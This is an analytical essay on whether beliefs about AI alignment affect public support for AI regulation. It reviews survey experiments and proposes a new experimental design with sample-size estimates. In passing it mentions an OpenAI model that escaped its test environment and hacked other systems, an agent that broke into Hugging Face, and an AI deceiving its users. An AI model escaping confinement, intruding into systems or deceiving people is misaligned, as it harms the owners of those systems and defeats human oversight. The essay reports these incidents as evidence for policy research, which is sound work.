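The clearest test of whether reassurance lowers support for oversight concerns jobs. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented political statement about automation and AI. The optimistic version predicted higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and a balanced version included both possibilities. In the comparison group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

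The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4.0, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Good news about AI can therefore reduce demand for political action, which is consistent with the claim, but the reduction was less than half the size of the increase from bad news. The optimistic statement also included a promise of policies to promote AI, so some readers may have wanted less intervention because they liked those policies.

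Support for less intervention did not extend to weaker rules for technology companies. When people chose from a list of policies, all three statements slightly increased support for regulating or breaking up big technology companies, although the optimistic statement's effect was of borderline statistical significance. Perhaps any statement about AI reminds people that they want these companies to be overseen.

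Research on communicating AI's dangers offers less evidence about policy. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia became more concerned after reading any of several stories about harm from AI. Stories about one identifiable victim had the largest effect. But concerned people may still not support a regulator, because they may blame a careless user or doubt that the government could have helped.

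Only one of these tests used a real case of a misaligned system. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August, in which participants reacted to messages about AI. The company concluded that one sequence of pro-safeguard messages worked with conservative and liberal men and women. It began with present problems such as job losses and harm to children, then described the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and ended with possible future catastrophes. Because the incident was only one part of the sequence, and there was no randomly chosen comparison group that didn't hear about it, the results can't show whether evidence of misalignment changed anyone's view of regulation.

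*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered in June 2026, may provide more evidence. It describes an experiment with 1,500 participants that uses videos and measures support for AI regulation, among other outcomes. With 250 people in each main group, the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about nine points or more on a yes-or-no question with 86% support, although an index based on several questions can detect smaller changes.

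All the completed experiments with a comparison group measured people's views soon after they had read something, so it is unknown whether the effects last. More importantly, the experiments changed beliefs about future catastrophes or jobs. None appears to have changed how aligned people think current AI systems are and then measured support for oversight. Research on seeing AI as human has not answered this question either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that describing AI in human terms may make speculative dangers feel more vivid, but notes that researchers have yet to establish whether it does.

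### An experiment that would test the claim

A suitable experiment could begin as He and colleagues' did, by asking people to predict an AI system's choices in a range of situations. Participants would also rate how well its choices match their own values and those of most people. One randomly chosen group would then see the system's actual choices. Another would see how accurately the system answers factual questions, to check whether any effect comes from learning about its alignment or just from learning more about AI. A comparison group would read something unrelated.

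Afterwards, everyone would rate the system's alignment again and give their views on specific policies, such as mandatory testing, licensing and a regulator. The questions should also cover a pause, since people seem to think about stopping AI differently from overseeing it. If the information worked only by changing perceived alignment, its effect on policy views would be:

effect of one point of perceived alignment = change in support / change in perceived alignment

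If seeing the real choices lowered perceived alignment by half a point on a five-point scale and raised support for licensing from 70% to 72%, each point of perceived alignment would reduce support by four percentage points. This estimate would be wrong if the information also affected support in other ways, for instance by making people distrust the company. Researchers would therefore also need to measure trust in the company and fear of future AI.

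The choice of examples would matter a lot, because correcting a misperception does not always make AI look worse. In He and colleagues' sharing tasks, GPT-4o gave strangers more than people expected. Participants who learned this might conclude that it was less like most people than they had thought, and also kinder. They could then rate its alignment lower without feeling a greater need for a regulator. An experiment that used only such cases could miss the effect of learning that an AI had deceived its users.

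Researchers could instead give two groups different true accounts of current systems. One group might read about a developer's tests that found little serious misbehaviour, and the other about the agent that broke into Hugging Face. These accounts would be closer to what people see in the news, but the results would be harder to interpret. Reading about a break-in may make people want better computer security without changing what they think of their chatbot's values.

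The study would need about 3,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 2.6 points from 86%, the size of the effect that the optimistic statement had on demand for intervention. Choosing a policy with support closer to 50% would leave more room for change in both directions, and asking how strongly people support it would reveal changes that a yes-or-no question misses. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether the effect had lasted.

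### Whether priority matters more than support

Defenders of the claim could reply that people can agree with a pollster without caring much about the issue, and that politicians respond more to what people care about. Belief in alignment could leave 86% in favour of safety standards but few of them willing to change their vote over the issue.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives this argument some support. In June 2025, surveys of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland found that the public considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, unemployment and several other issues. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public gives an issue low priority, lobbyists and officials have more influence over the outcome. They want to mobilise people in favour of regulation, so they have an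 interest in showing that stated support is not enough, but the distinction between supporting regulation and making it a priority is sound.

In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, almost 43% of participants said they intended to sign an online petition about AI and automation, but about 3% did. Support for intervention and willingness to act can also move in opposite directions. The balanced statement increased the share of participants who wanted politicians to intervene, but people who read either the balanced or the optimistic statement were about three points less willing to sign a petition.

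However, a low priority for AI is not evidence that people think it is aligned. A voter may consider AI dangerous and still worry more about a war or losing their job. Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk the least. Telling people about a threat to their work or family might therefore do more to raise AI's priority than persuading them that it is misaligned.

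The polling company Verasight found that support for regulating AI was highest among the people most likely to vote: 71% of Americans who vote in primary elections wanted significant regulation, compared with 59% of general-election voters and 50% of non-voters. This is some evidence that the majority who want regulation may act on their views, though it does not show that AI decides anyone's vote.

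The ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues also predates the incidents of 2026. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, but this forecast doesn't show how highly they prioritize it themselves. An experiment on perceived alignment could measure priority directly by asking participants to rank AI regulation against other issues, or to divide a small sum of money between campaigns for and against it.
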